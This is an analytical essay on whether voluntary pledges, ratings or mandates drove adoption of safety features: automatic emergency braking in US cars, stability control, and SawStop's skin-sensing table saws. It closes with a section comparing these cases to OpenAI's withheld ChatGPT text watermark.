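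National governments have little room to change these rules, but some differences will remain. Each country decides how far to compensate non-material losses such as pain. The directive gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries can choose, within limits, to remove that defence. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the person might have to seek any remaining compensation from the state.

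## Whether automatic braking in cars needed a mandate

Carmakers put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly every new US car after publicly promising to do so, although no federal law required it and many buyers had declined it as an option. If the promise was the reason, regulators could seek similar promises for other harm-avoidance features. But a promise alone might achieve little elsewhere if carmakers were responding to safety ratings or trying to head off a law.

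### From the 2015 challenge to the 2016 pledge

Only 1% of 2015 models had automatic emergency braking (AEB) as standard, according to an IIHS figure in Kelley Blue Book's *Automakers pledge to make automatic emergency braking standard*. In September 2015, ten carmakers with 57% of US sales told NHTSA and IIHS that they would make AEB standard on all their new cars, but gave no date.

Lowy (2015), in *Automakers commit to put automatic brakes in all cars*, reported that automatic emergency braking often came in a package with heated seats or faux leather, which raised its price. That June, a trade group for carmakers had opposed any legal requirement, saying consumers should decide whether to pay. Safety groups disliked the carmakers' new promise because it wasn't a legal requirement. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety wanted a binding standard, so that a car that fell short would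 face a recall. He also wanted a public process in which consumer groups could ask why a system that stops a car from 25 mph can't stop it from 50.

In January 2016, Ditlow's group and two others petitioned NHTSA to write such a standard. Two months later, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market pledged to fit AEB to almost all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and to those of up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would be three years faster than a rule, according to IIHS (2016).

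NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017. It explained in the Federal Register (2017) that a new rule often takes six to ten years to reach full effect, and that a detailed standard might freeze a technology that was still changing quickly. It relied instead on the pledge and its own consumer ratings, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), but kept open the possibility of a later rule. The petitioners had argued that neither the pledge nor the ratings were enforceable, and that the pledge required less than NHTSA's own tests did. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, told Consumer Watchdog that voluntary standards don't work.

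### How little the pledge required

A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. It didn't have to prevent a collision in either test.

The energy of a crash depends on the square of the speed, so braking from v₁ to v₂ before impact removes this share of the car's kinetic energy:

1 − (v₂/v₁)²

| Result before impact | Energy removed |
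|---|---|
| 12 mph to 2 mph | 97% |
| 25 mph to 15 mph | 64% |
| 12 mph to 7 mph | 66% |
| 25 mph to 20 mph | 36% |
| 62 mph to 52 mph (not tested) | 30% |

A car that slowed from 12 to 2 mph could qualify even if it didn't brake at all in the 25 mph test. The last row shows how much less the same 10 mph reduction helps on a fast road.

Carmakers certified their own systems. According to NHTSA's first progress report, a car also needed a collision warning that met two of the agency's three requirements. Each company had to equip 95% of the cars it produced, but did not have to include cars with manual gearboxes until the production year that began in September 2024.

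Although the bar was low, IIHS expected systems that met it to cut rear-end crashes by 40%, and PARTS later measured a similar benefit for early AEB in real traffic.

### How quickly each carmaker complied

Carmakers reported the percentage of their lighter vehicles with qualifying AEB. Each column covers the twelve months to the end of August.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
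|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
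| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
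| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

*Carried over from an earlier report.

NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* reports that the share of vehicles with the feature rose across the industry from less than a third in 2017 to about half in 2018. Consumer Federation of America's *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine* (2017) called the first year's progress good news for people buying luxury cars and unfortunate for everyone else. But the divide between luxury and other brands soon became less clear. Toyota reached 90% in 2018, while Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover were among the last to finish the rollout.

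Some of the zeros are misleading, because the table counts only systems that a company had reported as meeting the pledge. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) gives Jaguar Land Rover 0% for 2020 but notes that AEB was standard on all of the company's 2021 models. Part of the company's later rise may therefore reflect a change in reporting rather than AEB being added to more cars.

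The pledge also had no penalty for slipping back. Honda fell from 96% to 93% in 2022 because of supply problems, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). It recovered the next year. Companies that had reached 95% could stop reporting.

In 2023, all 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles. Progress was much less even for heavier vehicles, including large pickups and delivery vans.

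| Vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds with AEB | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 62% | 76% | 78% |
| General Motors | 0% | not reported | 6% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nissan | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stellantis | 11% | 34% | 47% |

General Motors had nevertheless already met the final goal, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), because the pledge set no separate target for heavier vehicles. If these make up a share w of a company's production, and the company fits AEB to a share h of them and a share l of its lighter vehicles, it needs only

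w·h + (1 − w)·l ≥ 0.95

With General Motors' 2023 figures (h = 0.06 and l = 0.98), the company passes if w is at most about 3%.

Stellantis was the last automaker to fulfill the pledge. On December 2, 2026, IIHS announced that the company had fitted AEB to all its heavier vehicles in the year to August. IIHS lists only Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis as having equipped all their heavier vehicles, so a buyer of a large Ford or General Motors pickup still has to check whether it has AEB.

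### What the federal standard adds

Congress ordered a rule on automatic braking in the November 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It covers all new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds.

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
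| Highest speed at which the brakes must react | 25 mph in the tests | 90 mph for a vehicle, 45 mph for a pedestrian |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid them in daylight and darkness |
| False positives | No test | Tests for needless braking |
| Coverage | 95% of each company's production | Every new vehicle |

The higher speeds make automatic braking harder to engineer. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. To avoid hitting a stationary car at 62 mph, the system has to recognise it from at least six times as far away, where it is more likely to mistake a shadow or a sign for a hazard. NHTSA's 2023 proposal made the task slightly easier by applying the 62 mph limit to tests in which the driver also brakes, and a 50 mph limit to tests in which the driver does nothing.

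*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* presents NHTSA's case for the rule. About 90% of new vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, but only about 65% could pass the tests in NHTSA's ratings program. Most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, the top speed in the pledge, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA also doubted that pedestrian AEB would spread as fast as the basic version, since it protects people outside the car. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

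Whether the rule is worth the money depends on the extra cost per car, which should be small where better software is enough and larger where a car needs new sensors. If Americans buy 15 million new vehicles a year, the rule saves about one life for every 41,000 vehicles. Each $100 added to the cost of a car would then come to about $4.1 million per life saved, without counting the 67 injuries that the rule also prevents or reduces for each life saved.

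The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider its automatic braking rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. That November, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions but left the main requirements almost unchanged. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

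The Alliance for Automotive Innovation then went to court, filing its *Petition for Review* (2025) on January 17, 2025. Three days later, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. The court put the case on hold in February while the government reviewed the rule, and had not resumed it by April 2026.

### The proposed delay to 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Its main evidence was preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency argued that more time would keep carmakers from releasing systems too early, and asked for data on whether the requirements are practicable.

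NHTSA had been more positive in 2024, when it reported that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided both a vehicle and a pedestrian dummy at speeds above those in its ratings tests. Both findings can be true, because a rule has to be achievable for every model in every required test, and good results from many cars don't show that it is.

Other tests show quick progress. When IIHS introduced a harder AEB test in 2024, only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested had earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The two groups contained different vehicles, so not all of the difference is improvement.

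Cathy Chase, who leads a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She pointed out that the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply, and that the government was also speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking too. She added that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB, but that is a weak reply to NHTSA's concern about how well the systems perform. Her point about time is stronger, since almost three years of the original period remained.

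If carmakers made no improvements during the extra two years, the delay would lead to about 724 more deaths over time, or twice the rule's annual benefit in lives saved. The real figure should be lower because many cars will improve anyway. To estimate it, NHTSA would have to predict what carmakers would do without the rule, and its past predictions of that kind have drawn criticism.

### Electronic stability control and rules that follow the industry

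Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) argues that US car-safety rules now mostly require what carmakers are already doing. When Congress created NHTSA's powers in 1966, it wanted rules that would force companies to develop new technology. Carmakers fought those rules in court and often won, so NHTSA largely gave up making them by the mid-1980s and turned to recalls. Congress later pushed the agency to write rules again. NHTSA issued eight major ones between 2003 and 2013, and Mashaw and Harfst found that all eight relied largely on technology that carmakers had already adopted, had promised, or could easily add.

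Their main example is electronic stability control (ESC), which accounts for more than half the benefits that NHTSA claimed for the eight rules. ESC was already on 29% of light vehicles in model year 2006, and carmakers planned to reach 71% by 2011. NHTSA's 2007 rule required 55% in 2009, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and every vehicle after that. Carmakers had almost no reason to sue, because they already planned to install ESC on most vehicles, the average cost was $58 a vehicle, and 98% of existing systems already met the technical requirements.

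NHTSA estimated that electronic stability control (ESC) on every vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year, and credited 1,547 to 2,534 of them to the rule. Mashaw and Harfst object that the rule could save that many every year only if carmakers would otherwise never have fitted ESC to more than 71% of new vehicles. Ford had already announced that it would fit ESC to all its vehicles, and any company that left out a cheap and common feature risked being sued. Mashaw and Harfst extend the trend and conclude that ESC would have reached every new vehicle between 2012 and 2015 without a rule.

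As a rough calculation, a straight line from 29% in 2006 to 71% in 2011 rises by 8.4 percentage points a year and reaches 100% during 2014.

| Model year | Trend without a rule | Minimum under the rule | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54% | 55% | 1 |
| 2010 | 63% | 75% | 12 |
| 2011 | 71% | 95% | 24 |
| 2012 | 79% | 100% | 21 |
| 2013 | 88% | 100% | 12 |
| 2014 | 96% | 100% | 4 |

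The differences add up to 74 percentage points, or about three-quarters of one year's new vehicles. On these assumptions, the rule would save roughly 3,900 to 7,100 lives in total. That is a large benefit for a cheap device, but it is less than NHTSA had estimated the rule would save every three years.

The trend line may be too optimistic, since the last few cheap models are often the slowest to change. NHTSA made this argument in 2024, noting that only about 70% of vehicles had ESC while it was part of the ratings program. But the mandate began at about that point, so the figure doesn't show how many vehicles would have had ESC without it. The planned 71% may also reflect some carmakers' preparations for the mandate, since Congress had ordered the ESC rule in 2005, before carmakers gave NHTSA those plans.

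AEB only partly fits this account. A rule that merely required some form of AEB would have codified existing practice, as the ESC rule did. FMVSS 127 instead requires a level of performance that many cars had not reached, and the industry responded as Mashaw and Harfst would expect, with petitions, a lawsuit and a request for more time. They think avoiding such fights also does harm, and argue that letting the industry set the timetable in the long dispute over airbags may well have led to more deaths.

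### Pledge, ratings or the threat of a rule

The best evidence that the pledge mattered comes from the companies that were last to meet its target. In the final year for lighter vehicles, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each rose by 24 to 26 percentage points and ended between 96% and 99%. Stellantis had jumped from 43% to 96% a year earlier. Ordinary product planning probably would not have brought all five just past 95% so close to the deadline. General Motors' heavier vehicles, which it could leave out without missing the target, stayed at 6%.

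The pledge explains less of the progress made by the early companies. Ten reached 95% by August 2020, two or three years ahead of schedule, and Mercedes-Benz and Tesla had already done so in 2017. Some companies had probably promised what they intended to do anyway.

Ratings better explain improvements that the pledge did not require. The pledge did not mention pedestrians, yet pedestrian AEB spread almost as widely as the basic version. IIHS began rating pedestrian AEB in 2019 and later made it a condition of its awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars that had it as standard. By 2022, most companies' standard systems earned the highest grade in IIHS's original AEB test, one grade above what the pledge required. Shared parts probably helped too.

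Timing can't separate the effect of ratings from that of the pledge, because the two overlapped from the start. When the first ten automakers made the pledge in September 2015, IIHS already required an automatic braking system for its highest award, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015).

Carmakers may also have acted to avoid a law. They opposed a mandate in 2015, and an NHTSA spokesman said that September that regulation was not "off the table". But uptake did not slow after NHTSA rejected the petition for a mandate in January 2017. In the production year that began in September 2017, the share of cars with automatic braking rose from 56% to 90% at Toyota and from 14% to 78% at Nissan. Companies plan cars years ahead, so a weaker threat of regulation might have taken time to affect uptake, and they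 knew that NHTSA could reconsider if they broke their pledge. However, keeping the pledge could no longer prevent a rule after Congress ordered one in November 2021, and the slowest companies still fulfilled it on time.

The federal rule also covers heavier vehicles, so they offer a partial test of whether the prospect of regulation was enough to make carmakers add automatic braking. If it had been, General Motors should have had little reason to treat its large pickups so differently from its cars. The pledge, the ratings and probably buyers all put less pressure on carmakers to add the feature to these vehicles. The comparison therefore suggests that the threat of a rule was not the whole explanation, but it does not show which of the other pressures had more effect.

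The slow progress of a rule for heavy trucks suggests that the threat of a mandate was weak anyway. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to start work on an automatic emergency braking rule for these trucks. In July 2026 it was still planning a revised proposal, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

Most likely, ratings and falling costs led the early companies to adopt automatic braking, while the pledge gave the late ones a deadline. The threat of a rule probably helped bring companies into negotiations in 2015 and 2016, but there is little evidence that it determined how quickly they adopted the feature afterwards.

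The pledge may also have delayed the rule, because NHTSA cited it as a reason to reject the 2016 petition. A rule started then, taking the usual six to ten years, would have reached full effect between 2022 and 2026 instead of in 2029 or 2031. It would probably have been weaker than FMVSS 127, because the technology was less mature, and it might have kept the legal standard low for years. The pledge brought basic AEB to drivers sooner, but it may have delayed systems that work for pedestrians at night.

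### Europe's mandate, and better tests of the cause

European law made automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard in 2022, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023). US carmakers reached about 90% adoption that same year without a mandate, so Europe's law didn't put it far ahead on basic equipment. This comparison is rough because the law's start date doesn't show how many cars already had AEB or how much extra time existing models got.

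Many carmakers sell in both markets, and those that had to fit AEB in Europe might have found it simpler to fit it everywhere, so European law may explain part of the American figures. But not every carmaker that sells in Europe did this. In the year to August 2022, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover fitted qualifying AEB to only 70% to 75% of their lighter vehicles for the US.

The European law covers features that the US pledge left out, including drowsiness detection and a system that prompts speeding drivers to slow down. Researchers could track how quickly those features spread in US cars. If they spread as fast as AEB did, the pledge was probably less important than it looks. If they remain rare on American versions of cars that have them in Europe, neither shared designs nor the European mandate can explain much of AEB's spread in the US.

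Carmakers' internal plans would be more direct evidence. If a company's plan from before September 2015 already made AEB standard by 2020, that would show that its pledge changed nothing. A plan that brought the date forward in 2016 would suggest that the pledge had an effect. Mashaw and Harfst could not get such plans from NHTSA for their work on ESC, because the agency treats them as trade secrets and did not release them even years later.

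The next few model years will be another test of whether ratings or regulation drives improvements in AEB, since the pledge is complete and the federal deadline may be five years away. IIHS's newer test includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, while the federal standard focuses on avoiding contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and with pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers are probably following the ratings if AEB improves mainly at detecting motorcycles and trailers, and are more likely preparing for the rule if it improves mainly at the highest speeds in the federal tests.

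## What happened to table saws that stop on contact with skin

Table saws that stop on contact with skin have been on sale in the United States since 2004, but most manufacturers still leave the feature out. Buyers' indifference to strangers can't explain this, because the feature protects the buyer's own fingers. SawStop dominates the supply, and in 2025 the federal government dropped its plan to require the feature.

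### How the saw detects a finger

On a table saw, the user pushes wood into a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. SawStop's system puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and the signal changes when skin touches it. A brake then slams an aluminium block into the blade while the blade drops below the table, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes.

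The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a test for these saws in the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). An artificial finger moves into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second, and the cut must be no deeper than 3.5 mm, so the saw has about 3.5 milliseconds to react. CPSC started from the 4 mm boundary between simple and complex cuts set by UL, a company that writes safety standards, and subtracted 0.5 mm because the artificial finger has no outer layer of skin.

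In 11 runs, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep. Cuts get steadily deeper with hand speed, so someone whose hand hits the blade at 2 metres per second might still need surgery. SawStop gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which involved a severe injury.

### Licensing talks and the 2003 petition

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, physicist and amateur woodworker, invented the system in 1999 and tried to license it to the big toolmakers. They turned it down. Most thought it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed, according to Woodworking Network, so Gass founded SawStop to make the saws. The company's founders also asked CPSC to set a standard for all table saws, and they stood to profit from it.

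| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2003 | Gass and others petition CPSC |
| 2004 | SawStop's first saw goes on sale |
| October 2011 | CPSC formally begins work on a rule |
| 2015 and 2016 | Two ballots to add contact sensing to UL's voluntary standard fail |
| May 2017 | CPSC proposes the 3.5 mm limit |
| November 2023 | CPSC publishes a revised proposal |
| February 2024 | SawStop offers to give up a key patent if a rule takes effect |
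| August 2025 | CPSC announces that it will withdraw the proposal |
| September 2025 | The withdrawal takes effect |

Gass also sought state legislation, giving more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators in support of a similar bill, which did not pass.

### What CPSC expected from a rule

CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 49,200 injuries that needed medical treatment in 2017, and that these injuries cost society $3.97 billion. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, which CPSC valued from jury awards, accounted for 69% of the total cost, and medical bills and lost work made up the rest.

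| | Bench saws (small, portable) | Contractor saws | Cabinet saws (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of table saws sold | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Injuries a year per 100,000 saws | 559 | 951 | 306 |
| Benefit per saw over its life | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Cost per saw over its life | $338–$1,210 | $531–$1,376 | $576–$1,276 |

CPSC put the net benefit of the rule at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This estimate is supposed to be based on contact sensing eliminating 90% of the cost of injuries, but the calculation seems to have used 100%. With 90%, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still large.

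CPSC also expected the rule to more than double the price of the cheapest bench saws, to at least $400, and to cut table saw sales by 17% to 50%. Some people would have kept old saws or turned to other tools, which would have reduced the rule's benefit. Richard Trumka Jr., a commissioner who supported the rule, had already stopped using a table saw after several close calls and made long cuts with a circular saw instead.

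A bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary blade guards already prevent many injuries. UL's standard has required a newer, modular guard since 2010. CPSC studied injuries from 2017 and found the risk about seven times higher on saws with the older guard. The study's figures imply that about 56% of saws had the newer guard by then, so injuries per saw should have fallen by nearly half. Instead, emergency rooms treated 34.7 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010 and 38.1 in 2017. Pollitzer and Kim (2019) acknowledged in *Table Saw Update 2019* that CPSC's staff could not explain the conflict.

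How much the newer guard reduces injuries could change the case for a rule on cheap saws. If it cuts the risk sevenfold, a new bench saw causes only about 27% of the average injury cost. The benefit of contact sensing then falls from $3,153 to roughly $850, which is within the range of estimated costs. But the injury trend and users' behaviour are evidence against a reduction that large. The guard was off in 22 of the 25 injuries that CPSC examined on saws with the newer design, about the same proportion as with the older one.

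### Why owners might decline to protect themselves

SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, while other bench saws started at $139. A buyer who accepted CPSC's averages would pay the extra $761 to avoid $3,153 of harm. If the buyer ignored pain and suffering, however, the harm avoided would be only about $980, slightly more than the $879 total for the price difference and $118 in replacement parts.

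On average, a bench saw has about a 5.6% chance of causing a treated injury over ten years, but someone who uses it twice a year faces much less risk than someone who uses it every day. Critics complained that CPSC had measured injuries per saw rather than per cut, and CPSC replied that it lacked the data to do otherwise. About 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Many opponents wanted contact sensing to remain optional, and some owned a SawStop.

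Nuisance stops add to the cost. Wet wood and metal conduct electricity and can trigger the brake, so SawStop's saws have a bypass mode that temporarily turns the system off. Each time the brake fires, it uses up a $95 cartridge and usually ruins a blade worth $30 to $90. Replacing both takes about 15 minutes.

SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that a saw's safety system activates about once every nine years, which is about 20 times the rate of treated injuries on bench saws. SawStop's customers may use their saws more than most people, and some activations prevent cuts too small to need a doctor, but many are probably false positives. Even so, if a needless stop costs $185 and the average injury costs $80,650, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real injury is above about 1 in 440.

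### The $1.5 million verdict against Ryobi

In April 2005, Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw. His employer had bought the saw for $179, so the person who chose it wasn't the one who got hurt. Osorio sued, arguing that the design was defective. His main witness, Gass, testified that he had shown Ryobi his system in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw.

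Ryobi replied that a saw with the system would be larger, heavier and more expensive, and that Osorio's claim was really against every cheap portable saw. The jury awarded him $1.5 million. It also found him 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award because Ryobi had breached its implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict, explaining that under Massachusetts law a jury could weigh the added cost and weight against the danger, and that neither automatically defeated the claim (Torruella, 2011, *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.*).

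Osorio also alleged that makers shared an understanding that if one of them adopted SawStop's system, the others would be easier to sue. Trumka argued similarly in 2023 that sellers seemed afraid a safer model would expose them to lawsuits over their other saws. The appeals court did not decide whether Osorio's allegation was true. The jury had also heard that Ryobi was developing contact sensing in a joint venture with competitors, so the makers were not simply ignoring the technology.

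The threat of lawsuits was evidently too weak to make them adopt it. CPSC estimated that contact sensing would add $193 to $651 to the cost of making a bench saw, excluding royalties. If it prevents $3,153 of harm and buyers pay nothing extra for it, the maker breaks even only if it would otherwise have to pay for between

193/3,153 ≈ 6% and 651/3,153 ≈ 21%

of that harm. Royalties and lawsuits over faulty brakes would raise these percentages. By the time of the appeal ruling in 2011, no major toolmaker had adopted SawStop's system.

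### Bosch's saw and SawStop's patents

Bosch departed from other manufacturers in 2016 by releasing the REAXX, a portable saw that also detected skin electrically. It fired a small explosive charge that pushed the blade below the table instead of braking it. This left the blade intact, and each $100 cartridge worked twice. In CPSC's tests the REAXX cut no deeper than 2.5 mm, so it protected fingers about as well as SawStop's saw.

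SawStop had already complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents. In case 337-TA-965, a judge found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents but not two others. The commission asked for evidence on the public interest, including whether SawStop could meet the demand for such saws by itself (USITC, 2016). It then banned imports of the REAXX and its cartridges and ordered Bosch's US company to stop selling them (USITC, *Issuance of a Limited Exclusion Order and a Cease and Desist Order*, 2017). The saw remained available in Canada (JLC, *The Fate of REAXX*).

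Patents had therefore removed a working safety feature from American shops. SawStop could fairly answer that it had spent years developing a product that established companies had rejected, and that a small inventor would have little protection from those companies without patents.

An appeals court upheld the ban in February 2018. That December, SawStop told the trade commission that it had agreed a licence with Bosch and asked it to change the orders. The commission refused because the orders already allowed licensed sales (USITC's *Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding* (2019)). Yet in 2023 Bosch still did not sell a contact-sensing saw in the United States. The terms of the licence or Bosch's view of the market might explain this.

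### The vote, the patent offer and the withdrawal

CPSC approved its revised proposal by three votes to one in October 2023. Peter Feldman, who voted against it, objected that the rule might create a monopoly, because SawStop held more than 100 related patents and CPSC didn't know the status of most of them or the terms on which other makers could license them. Trumka thought the proposal too slow, because makers would have three years to comply and table saws would injure another 150,000 people in that time. Both statements appear in CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023).

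The proposal allowed any technology that met the 3.5 mm limit, and CPSC hoped that the three-year wait would give makers time to develop new systems or negotiate licences. But of the 23 companies that supplied table saws to the US market, only SawStop, Bosch and Felder had ever sold one with contact sensing or something similar. Felder's system, offered on a saw that cost more than $25,000, senses an approaching hand and uses electromagnets to pull the blade away before contact. The rule could therefore still have left most makers dependent on SawStop for years.

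To answer this objection, SawStop promised to dedicate US Patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day a rule took effect. According to the company's statement in Industry Today, opponents had called that patent their main obstacle. The offer was a real concession, but it covered only one patent, and makers would have had to spend up to three years redesigning their saws before they could be sure that patent was free to use.

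The condition was never met. By August 2025 Feldman was CPSC's acting chairman, and the agency announced it would withdraw the proposal and several others. CPSC (2025) said that such rules failed to advance safety, and Feldman criticised regulations that add unnecessary costs, reduce competition or limit consumer choice. The Federal Register (2025) notice took effect on September 29 and contained no new estimate of injuries or costs. CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to try again.

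The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had also called for the table saw rule to be dropped. According to Adams in *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the National Consumers League replied that the rule did not favor any one technology and accused the FTC of putting makers' profits ahead of safety.

### Blade guards spread much faster

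The newer blade guard is a good comparison because the same companies had to decide whether to fit it to the same saws. It reached the US market in 2007, and UL changed its standard that year to require it from January 2010. By then virtually all new table saws had it, according to Pollitzer and Kim. Adoption may have been less complete than that, since the makers' trade group later gave lower figures for saws sold in 2017, ranging from 80% of bench saws to 25% of cabinet saws. Contact sensing went on sale three years before the guard, but UL's standard never required it and most makers left it out. This supports the view that makers build what the tests measure, even when the standard is voluntary.

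The guard was also much simpler. Under a contact-sensing standard, makers would have had to pay SawStop, a competitor, or spend at least several hundred thousand dollars on a system that avoided its patents. CPSC guessed that royalties would be about 8% of a saw's wholesale price, or $16 on a $200 saw, which is small compared with the other costs. But SawStop did not have to offer those terms, so makers had a reason to oppose the standard even if they thought the technology worked.

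Technical problems probably explain some of the early delay, especially on small saws, which have to absorb the shock of a sudden stop. They explain less of the delay now. SawStop's 68-pound compact saw passed CPSC's test, and CPSC's engineers fitted a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw. The brake stopped the blade without damage, but that trial did not test whether the saw could detect a finger or retract its blade.

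Patents can't explain the whole delay either, since Gass offered licences from the start and Bosch had one by the end of 2018. Most likely, makers left contact sensing out because it would have doubled the price of their cheapest saws and no standard required it. SawStop's patents then kept out the one major rival that had added it anyway.

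## What this implies for AI safety features without mandates

AI developers, like the makers of table saws, often decide for themselves whether to add a safety feature. A chatbot can refuse dangerous requests, alert a parent, or mark its own writing as AI-generated. Until recently, few laws required any of these features. The closest parallel to the saw is a text watermark that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, developed and then held back for years.

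A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but a detector can find. It works as a warning because a teacher or editor who runs the detector learns that a chatbot probably helped write the text.

### The watermark that OpenAI held back

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, while working on safety at OpenAI. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's version had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", as The Decoder (2024) recounts. The tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text, according to internal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*.

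OpenAI had also run two surveys in April 2023, and Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's figures from them in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

These answers resemble the choices of the driver who declines a safety option but supports a law that makes everyone buy it. A watermark mostly benefits people who read or grade the text. The person who pays for the chatbot often gets nothing from the watermark, and a student who wants to hide the chatbot's help is worse off. The mention of a rival also matters, because a rule that covered every company would leave dissatisfied users with fewer alternatives. Willison concluded that a company acting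 alone would put itself at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could use another model.

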